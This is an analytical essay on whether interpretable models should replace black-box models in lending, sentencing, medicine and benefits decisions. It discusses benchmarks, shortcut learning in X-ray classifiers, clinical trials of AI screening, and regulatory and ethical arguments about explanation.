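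Both kinds of model have improved since then. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. One was the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), an additive model that fits a curve for each feature and can include terms for pairs of features. It could therefore represent the loan example, in which a short history matters only when utilisation is high. The other models included *boosted trees*, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and *tabular foundation models*, which are large networks trained in advance on many other tables.

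The table below gives AUC results on five of the datasets. The *AUC* is the probability that a model scores a random positive case (such as a customer who defaulted) higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Prediction | Linear model | Additive model (EBM) | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.801 |
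| Default by credit card customers | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.844 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.843 | 0.852 |

On the first three datasets, the additive model comes within 0.004 of the best opaque one, a smaller difference than the variation between data splits. On bankruptcy it beats XGBoost but trails the best foundation model by 0.017, and on coupons the gap is 0.045. Interactions between features probably explain these larger gaps. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features.

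Across all 51 datasets, the EBM ranks well below the leaders. Erickson and colleagues' published ratings imply that the top model would beat it on about 83% of datasets. But those ratings depend only on which model wins, so a lead of 0.002 on home equity credit counts as much as a lead of 0.045 on coupons.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records, is less favourable to simple models. TabPFN-3, a foundation model, had the best average AUC, at 0.764, and the best boosted trees reached 0.750. In a further experiment on six large datasets, adjusted so that 15% of customers defaulted, TabPFN-3 scored 0.783 and logistic regression 0.716.

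That last gap is too large to dismiss, but the benchmark did not include an EBM or any similar additive model. On the credit card data in the table above, the additive model closes about nine-tenths of the gap between the linear model and the best opaque one. The AUC also measures only how well a model ranks customers. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08. A lender could correct this bias afterwards, and would need to if it used the predictions to decide how much money to set aside for losses.

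A lender that wants an interpretable model also has to try more than one kind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, including EBMs and decision trees proven to be the best of their size. EBMs did consistently well at predicting quantities. But for yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's properties did not help predict which method would do best on it. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. A lender's failed first attempt is therefore weak evidence that no good interpretable model exists.

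### Why accurate simple models are often available

Rudin explains the close results with the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. It is the set of all models whose loss (a measure of error) is within a chosen margin of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of model f, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is the margin. A margin makes sense because data are limited. Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 past customers and it classifies 70% of them correctly. Chance typically shifts that figure by about 1.4 percentage points, so the lender has no good reason to prefer this model to one that scores 69%.

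The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. If 100 simple models each have an independent 1% chance of falling within the margin, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If a larger set raises each model's chance to 5%, the figure rises to 99.4%. Real models resemble one another, so the true probabilities are lower, but they still rise with the size of the set.

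Rudin does not claim to have proved this theory. A large set of accurate models might contain only complicated ones. Many different neural networks classify photographs about equally well, yet no short rule about individual pixels is nearly as accurate. The argument works only if simple models have some chance of being accurate, so the measurements matter more than the theory.

### Photographs and text

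A single pixel's brightness means nothing by itself, so a points system for the pixels in a photograph would be useless even though people could read it. Rudin accepts that interpretability needs a different definition for images and describes a network that classifies birds by comparison. During training, the network selects parts of the images as prototypes, such as the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then scores how closely parts of a new photograph resemble the prototypes and adds up the scores for each species. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones from which Rudin's colleagues derived them.

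Users can interpret the final sum in such a network, but not how the network judges resemblance to a prototype. They can see that it matched a bird's throat to a prototype without knowing whether it responded to colour, texture or lighting. Written language is harder still, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A bank could use a language model to extract facts from an applicant's letters and then feed those facts into a points system. People could read the rule that produced the decision, but they still couldn't see how the model extracted the facts.

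### When a small loss of accuracy is costly

Critics can also object that readability does not justify using a less accurate model when lives are at stake. If a hospital screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a disease, a model that finds 90% of cases instead of 89% finds ten more patients. Rudin replies that such differences often shrink or reverse when people can read a model and improve the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results helped the team correct the data and abandon false assumptions. This improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were sparse.

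This is a good reason to use interpretable models during development, but a weaker reason to use one as the final model, because an opaque model could also be trained on the corrected data. The asthma case is a better reply because it shows that the model that is more accurate in testing can be more dangerous in use.

Neither reply removes a large gap in performance. On a dataset about the health risks of pregnant women, Erickson and colleagues measured *log-loss*, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. The EBM scored 0.557 and the best foundation model 0.405, which means they gave the correct answer a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 57% and 67%. If a gap like this survived serious attempts to improve the EBM, insisting on using it could harm patients. Rudin's conclusion doesn't require using it in that case, because it rules out opaque models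 only where an interpretable one performs as well. Rudin takes a stronger position in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, doubting that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision.

### Models that are simple only in form

A rule set with hundreds of rules or an additive model with hundreds of curves is interpretable in form but too long for most people to read. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, calls additive models highly interpretable only "if they are adequately simple". Rudin answers that a long model can still give short and exact reasons. If a lender denies anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, it can show an applicant one condition they met, which was enough by itself for the denial.

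A loan applicant may meet two conditions for denial. If the lender disclosed only one, the applicant could correct it and still be denied. The lender should therefore list every condition that the applicant's file meets, which is easy with a rule set. An auditor looking for discrimination would still have to read hundreds of rules, so restricting the length of the rule set, as the penalty λ does in CORELS, matters more to auditors than to applicants.

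### Readable models and wrong conclusions

People can read a simple model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the world. For example, a linear model can give a large weight to a suppressor variable, and the asthma rule was clear but misleading. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that additive models in the same Rashomon set, which have similar accuracy, can show significantly different patterns. One might show risk rising steadily with age while another shows a sudden jump at 60, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal which is right.

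This objection does not defeat Rudin's argument, which is about how a model works, not how the world works. Rudin even welcomes the variety of models, since an expert can choose the one that makes the most sense. The risk is that the expert will choose the one that confirms an existing belief.

Simple models can still be unfair. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. The advantage of a simple model is that everyone debating its fairness can see how it works.

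### Who should have to prove what

The argument succeeds for decisions that rest on a table of meaningful features, where tests show that opaque models perform little or no better than interpretable ones. Predicting reoffending is the clearest case. Much consumer credit probably qualifies too, if the comparison uses a modern additive model, and so do some medical risk scores. The argument fails for tasks that depend on images or free text, and for tables where complicated interactions give opaque models a clear lead. In those cases, supporters of an opaque model need another justification, such as evidence that it is reliable.

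Nobody can tell in advance which group a new task belongs to, so someone has to find out. Rudin proposes a rule that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both rules put that burden on the organisation that wants the opaque model. That seems right, because the organisation has the data and chose the model, whereas a defendant like Loomis has neither the records nor the money to build an alternative.

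The milder rule has a loophole, because a company that profits from a secret model has little reason to try hard to build a readable one. One poor attempt is almost no evidence that a good readable model is impossible, since the best method varies so much between datasets. A regulator could require the company to try several methods, and could set beforehand how many extra missed diagnoses or bad loans would be acceptable in exchange for a readable model. Where privacy allows, it could also make the company release its data to outsiders. FICO released its data and received a readable model that it had not asked for.

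## The argument that tested black boxes can be acceptable

Rudin's rule allows an opaque model where no interpretable one performs as well, but the model's supporters then need another reason to rely on it. Most point to its results. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made this case on Twitter in February 2020. He imagined a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but can't explain its methods and a human surgeon who cures 80%, and asked whether people would want the law to ban the AI. In a December 2018 interview, which *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes, Hinton had already opposed regulators insisting on explanations.

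Many patients would choose the AI surgeon because its cure rate is ten percentage points higher. Even those who preferred the human surgeon might not want to forbid everyone else from choosing the AI. But the example is easy partly because Hinton gives the cure rates as facts. A real patient would have to infer them from past operations and decide whether they apply to the next one.

### What a cure rate leaves out

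A surgeon's cure rate depends on which patients the surgeon treats. In these invented records, each surgeon has operated on 1,000 people:

| | AI surgeon | Human surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Early tumours | 846 of 900 cured (94%) | 475 of 500 cured (95%) |
| Late tumours | 54 of 100 cured (54%) | 325 of 500 cured (65%) |
| All patients | 900 of 1,000 cured (90%) | 800 of 1,000 cured (80%) |

The human surgeon does better with both kinds of tumour. The AI has the higher overall rate only because nine-tenths of its patients had early tumours. A trial that assigned patients to surgeons at random would make the two groups similar and remove this distortion.

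The number of operations matters too. If each surgeon had treated only 100 people in such a trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 20 percentage points. With 1,000 each, it would run from about 7 to 13. The patient would also want to know how long after surgery the researchers checked for a cure, what side effects people suffered, and whether the manufacturer has updated the software since the trial. A hospital with different scanners might get different results.

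None of this information concerns how the AI decides where to cut. This supports Hinton's position, because a patient could have excellent grounds for choosing the AI without any explanation of its methods. But those grounds would come from a well-designed trial, and the 90% figure alone does not show that one took place.

### Drugs that nobody could explain

Defenders of tested black boxes often begin by comparing them to drugs. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes the philosopher Alex London, who pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain. If evidence of benefit justifies prescribing these drugs, it seems similar evidence could justify relying on an AI.

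Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from cancer patients, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because people taking the supplements had higher rates of cancer and death than those who were not.

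*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that the comparison with drugs is misguided because medicine requires different levels of understanding for different tools. Only trained specialists, for example, may operate an X-ray machine. The point about training is fair, but radiographers need to know how to use the machine safely and when its images are unreliable, and someone could learn the same things about an opaque model.

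A more serious difference is that a drug is the same substance in every hospital, even if patients respond to it differently, whereas an image model may perform differently when a hospital changes its scanner. The analogy therefore supports using a tested model only under conditions like those of the test, and with an opaque model it can be hard to know which conditions matter.

### Belief from a reliable process

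Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory, *computational reliabilism*, of why a doctor may believe an output that nobody can explain. Under this theory, believing a result is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it usually yields trustworthy results. In their example, an AI calculates chemotherapy doses, and hospital staff may trust a dose because the system is reliable, even though they cannot follow the calculation.

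Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers have compared the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness tests show that a result is not an artefact of some simplification in the model.
- Similar systems have a record of successes and failures.
- Experts have judged the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency instead. Suppose a second program produces a heat map or a decision tree meant to show how the first one works. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This argument works well against an explanation that nobody has checked, less well against a counterfactual that someone has tested on the model itself, and hardly at all against a short rule list that makes the decision. Durán and Jongsma still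 suggest adding transparency as a further sign of reliability.

Reliability also varies from place to place. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. A doctor therefore needs evidence that the system is reliable in the hospital where it will be used.

### Whether explanations can vouch for one case

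The remaining premise is that explanations cannot do better than testing. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) defend it in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map may show that a model relied on the right part of a chest X-ray without showing which feature it used there, such as a patch of infection or the edge of the heart. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model used the feature a doctor would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers audit a model, but don't think current methods can reassure a doctor about its output for an individual patient. They recommend thorough validation in many different populations instead.

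A reliability figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether a system is right in a particular case. Suppose an AI makes the right diagnosis 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, each case has only two possible diagnoses, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right in 18% of cases, and only the doctor in 8%. When they disagree, the AI is right 18/26 of the time, or 69%. A doctor who always deferred to it would follow bad advice in almost a third of disagreements. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes this as the "reconciliation problem", in which clinicians who can't understand how a system reached its output can't rationally resolve their disagreements with it.

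One experiment suggests that explanations can help here. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with the help of an AI, and some also saw explanations. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of diseased images that people caught and the share of healthy images that they cleared. The last column follows from the other two by arithmetic:

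| | Balanced accuracy | Diseased images caught | Healthy images cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with unexplained AI | 79.1% | 90.4% | 67.8% |
| Radiologists with explained AI | 83.8% | 90.4% | 77.2% |
| AI alone | 82.2% | 71.4% | 93.0% |

The explanations reduced radiologists' false alarms but did not help them find more disease. This counts against the claim that explanations are useless for individual patients, but it doesn't refute the reliability argument, because the explanations were themselves judged by testing results. A hospital that adopts explanations because an experiment showed that they reduce errors is treating them as one more component to validate.

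### X-rays that gave away the hospital

The case against the reliability argument rests largely on models that passed a test for the wrong reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in a network run by Indiana University.

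The researchers trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH together, then tested it on new images. They measured its performance by AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training images | 0.815 |

A ranking that ignored the images and put every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. It did so well because about nine in ten patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, while about four in five of the others came from NIH. A network could exploit the same difference, because the images contain signs of which hospital they came from. A second network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One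 clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The model performed about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai. It seems to have become worse only in comparison with the figure of 0.931, which is misleading because the model's ability to tell the two hospitals apart inflated it. Indiana's figure is uncertain because it had only 39 images with pneumonia, and Mount Sinai applied the pneumonia label more liberally than the other hospitals.

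To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model scored 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had it, the score rose to 0.899 on the combined test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a similar problem early in the pandemic. Many published models had learned from COVID-19 images from one source and images without COVID-19 from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way, the models lost about half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere, and simpler models did not transfer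 any better. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used richer data and still found high accuracy on sources seen in training and poor accuracy on new ones.

### Whether better testing would have been enough

Testing the pneumonia model separately on each of the two hospitals would have caught its problem without any explanation of how the model worked. An outside test would also have caught much of the problem with the COVID-19 models.

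But outside tests don't catch every shortcut, because some shortcuts also work on outside data. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is visible on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues warn that a model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then score well in any hospital that uses these tubes, but it would fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet received one. DeGrave and colleagues found that their models relied on how patients were positioned and that this clue also worked on the outside images, so even the half of the performance that survived was partly spurious.

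A stricter test would still expose these faults. Researchers could run the model on patients as they arrive, before anyone has treated them, using the same scanners for sick and healthy patients. A model that relies on tubes would then miss most collapsed lungs. If the researchers also randomly assigned patients to care with or without the model and measured their health afterwards, they would find no benefit from a shortcut that helped nobody.

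Such a trial finds the fault by exposing patients to it, unless the researchers run the model silently, without acting on its output. Someone must also think of the right conditions to test. Mount Sinai used scanners from one manufacturer on its wards and from another in its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. A network could tell the two departments' images apart perfectly, and the researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand.

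Explanations can suggest where to look for shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps, which often highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the images. They then swapped markers between images and found that the predictions changed more than after random swaps of the same size, which confirmed that the model relied on the markers. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence better supports a narrower rule, that developers must search for shortcuts before they deploy a model, with explanations as one tool among several. Under that rule, doctors wouldn't need to see the heat maps.

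Test results can also become outdated when a hospital's scanners, software or patients change, so the reliability argument requires hospitals to keep checking a model's results for as long as they use it.

### What recent trials show

Some of the most impressive recent results come from simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which generalist physicians and an AI system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

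These differences are large, but they concern diagnoses, whereas Hinton's figures are cure rates. A simulated patient cannot deteriorate while waiting for a test or recover because of a correct diagnosis. The study also does not show how well physicians and the AI would perform in a real clinic, where patients forget symptoms and records have gaps.

Breast screening offers evidence from real patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read most examinations and two read those with the highest scores. The AI marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided whom to call back. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

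| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening was due | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The second row matters most because it counts many of the cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance, but the study was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was not worse. AI-supported screening also cut the number of readings by about 44%. These results are good evidence that a hospital can use an opaque model to allocate its radiologists' attention without missing more cancers.

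The trial does not show that the AI saves lives, because it did not measure deaths and some of the additional cancers detected might never have caused harm. It tested one AI system in one country, with images from one manufacturer's machines. Radiologists stayed in charge, so the trial is evidence for radiologists working with AI, whereas Hinton's hypothetical AI surgeon works alone.

Specialists closer to Hinton's example remain cautious. *Beyond the Black Box*, a review of AI in neurosurgery, concludes that AI is ready to support decisions but that "the black box must be opened" before anyone trusts it with high-stakes ones. It also calls for external validation to become standard. The review gives good reasons for caution, such as tissue that changes shape during an operation and irreversible mistakes. But these are reasons to demand very strong evidence that the system works, which an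 explanation of the AI would not provide by itself.

### What regulators require

Medical device regulators largely follow the reliability argument. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that a device is safe and effective for a stated use, but does not require its model to be interpretable. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist to interpret them. The company enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It had to show, in tests specified in advance, that the system caught more than 85% of cases and cleared more than 82.5% of people without the disease. The system caught 87.2% and cleared 90.7%.

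Most AI devices have to meet a lower standard. They reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often using stored images and rarely a randomised trial. The European Union's device rules require a clinical evaluation before sale and continued collection of evidence afterwards, but for many devices this evidence also falls well short of a trial like MASAI. Regulators therefore accept the principle behind Hinton's example but do not always require data as good as he assumes.

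Intelligibility does matter in one part of American law. Since 2016, some software that advises clinicians has been exempt from device regulation if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The law thus treats a doctor's ability to check the reasoning as a safeguard that can partly replace testing, and the FDA asks for evidence where the doctor cannot check it.

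*Black-box assisted medical decisions* reaches a similar position on ethical grounds. It argues that a physician may use a black box as a "co-pilot" if the physician can independently confirm the result, as a writer can confirm a spelling checker's correction. A physician can often confirm a suggested diagnosis by ordering a scan or a biopsy, but cannot confirm a prediction that a patient has a 30% chance of dying within a year, because no examination of the patient today would show whether that number is right.

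### Claims that reliability cannot answer

A model can be highly reliable and still leave a doctor unsure what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects whether a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety. Others, also for safety, would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can fully accept the prediction. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability justifies believing a result but not acting on it, and that deciding to act requires judgement and a conversation about values.

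Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this compelling but still see reasons for fear, including the gap between justified belief and justified action. The gap is wide if a doctor must weigh a recommendation against the patient's wishes without knowing what the recommendation is based on. Suppose a system ranks treatments by how much longer patients live, but the patient cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is that the system offers too little choice. It could list several treatments with their risks, and the doctor could discuss them without explaining the algorithm. That seems right, provided someone tells the patient what the ranking measures.

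*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* adds that medicine involves relationships between people, and that an opaque system deprives patients of answers to key questions about their treatment. Ordinary explanation methods may not supply those answers. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. A patient who asks "Why this operation?" probably wants to hear about the tumour and the alternatives, and a list of influential pixels would not help.

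Outside medicine, the claim to an explanation can be stronger. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases a moral right, independent of what the law requires, on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People live under large institutions, such as employers and welfare offices, that they cannot easily avoid. To look after their own interests, they need to know the rules well enough to act on them before a decision is made, and why a decision went against them so that they can point out a mistake or an injustice.

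Accuracy cannot meet the demand for explanation in Vredenburgh's argument. A claimant who receives the wrong decision gains nothing from learning that the system is right about 97% of other people. Even a claimant who receives the right decision may have an interest in knowing what to change. However, an institution could meet the demand without an interpretable model by providing a tested counterfactual and an accurate account of the rules, if the account were complete enough to act on.

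### Whether AI should meet a higher standard than people

Human decision-makers are often opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people without good reason. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli and colleagues reject the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. People explain their decisions by citing beliefs and aims, and nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a ruling. On this view, an AI that gives the same everyday kind of reasons has explained enough. Since people sometimes invent their reasons afterwards, even when they are sincere, the human standard may be lower than it looks.

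*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) argues that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation, and applies its arguments to settings such as automated transport. It denies that everyday reasons are always enough to explain a machine's decisions.

Several differences between people and models support them. If a hospital employs 50 radiologists, their habits differ, so their errors partly cancel out. A single model that replaced them all would repeat the same error on every similar patient. People also share common sense, so a colleague can usually guess which cases will confuse a doctor, but few would guess that a metal token could affect a model's diagnosis of pneumonia. Asking for more evidence about a model is also less of a burden, because engineers can rerun it on a thousand altered files without harming or offending it.

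These differences justify asking more of AI in some respects, mainly more testing. None of them shows that a patient should prefer the human surgeon once a good trial has confirmed the AI's higher cure rate. Comparing AI with humans can also support requiring explanations. If a benefits officer must give reasons for a refusal, that duty should remain when a model replaces the officer. This is not a double standard, because the same requirement applied to the officer.

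### A diagnosis, a prison sentence and a benefit refusal

The reliability argument works much better for some decisions than for others:

| | Diagnosis from a scan | Prison sentence | Refusal of a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people measure whether it was right? | Usually, by a biopsy or later illness | Only in part | Yes, by checking the legal conditions |
| Are conditions stable? | Until the scanners, patients or software change | Policing and arrest patterns change | Until the rules change |
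| Can people reverse a mistake? | Often, if a second test comes before treatment | Nobody can give back time in prison | The office can repay money but cannot undo an eviction |
| Is there a duty to give reasons? | Yes, mainly for the treatment | Yes, to the defendant and the public | Yes, to the claimant |

The argument is strong for diagnosis. Hospitals can find out which patients had the disease, retest the model after buying a new scanner, and confirm a positive result before they treat anyone. The doctor can justify a treatment without explaining how the model reached its result. Surgery is harder to reverse, so Hinton's AI surgeon would need better evidence than a screening tool, but hospitals can measure cure rates and patients can consent to the risk.

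The argument is weak for prison sentences. Researchers can see whether people commit another offence after release, but not what a prisoner would have done if the judge had let them go. Arrest records also reflect where the police look for crime. More fundamentally, a sentence depends partly on what the offender deserves, which no dataset records. A judge who relied on a score that predicted reoffending with 90% accuracy would have evidence about one consideration, and would still have to give the defendant reasons for the whole sentence.

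The benefit refusal is the most instructive case because accuracy is easy to measure but does not by itself justify the decision. Entitlement depends on legal conditions, such as income or disability. Someone who meets them has a right to the money, even if most people with similar files do not qualify. Statistical resemblance to past refusals is therefore the wrong kind of reason to refuse a claim, however well it predicts.

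Giving reasons can also reduce the number of mistakes left uncorrected. Suppose that among 10,000 entitled claimants, an opaque system wrongly refuses 300 and a readable one wrongly refuses 400. The opaque system gives no reasons, so few people know what to challenge, and appeals correct only 10% of its mistakes, leaving 270. The readable system does give reasons, and appeals correct half of its mistakes, leaving 200. In this hypothetical case, an agency that compared only the two models would choose the opaque one, which leaves more people without their money. Agencies should therefore test the whole procedure, including appeals.

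Whether good test results are enough can also depend on how a model is used. A prediction of how long a patient would survive after a liver transplant can help the patient decide whether to have the operation, and good test results may be enough to justify that use. If a hospital uses the same prediction, with the same accuracy, to refuse the patient a place on the waiting list, the patient loses out to other people and has reason to ask why, because they need grounds for an appeal.
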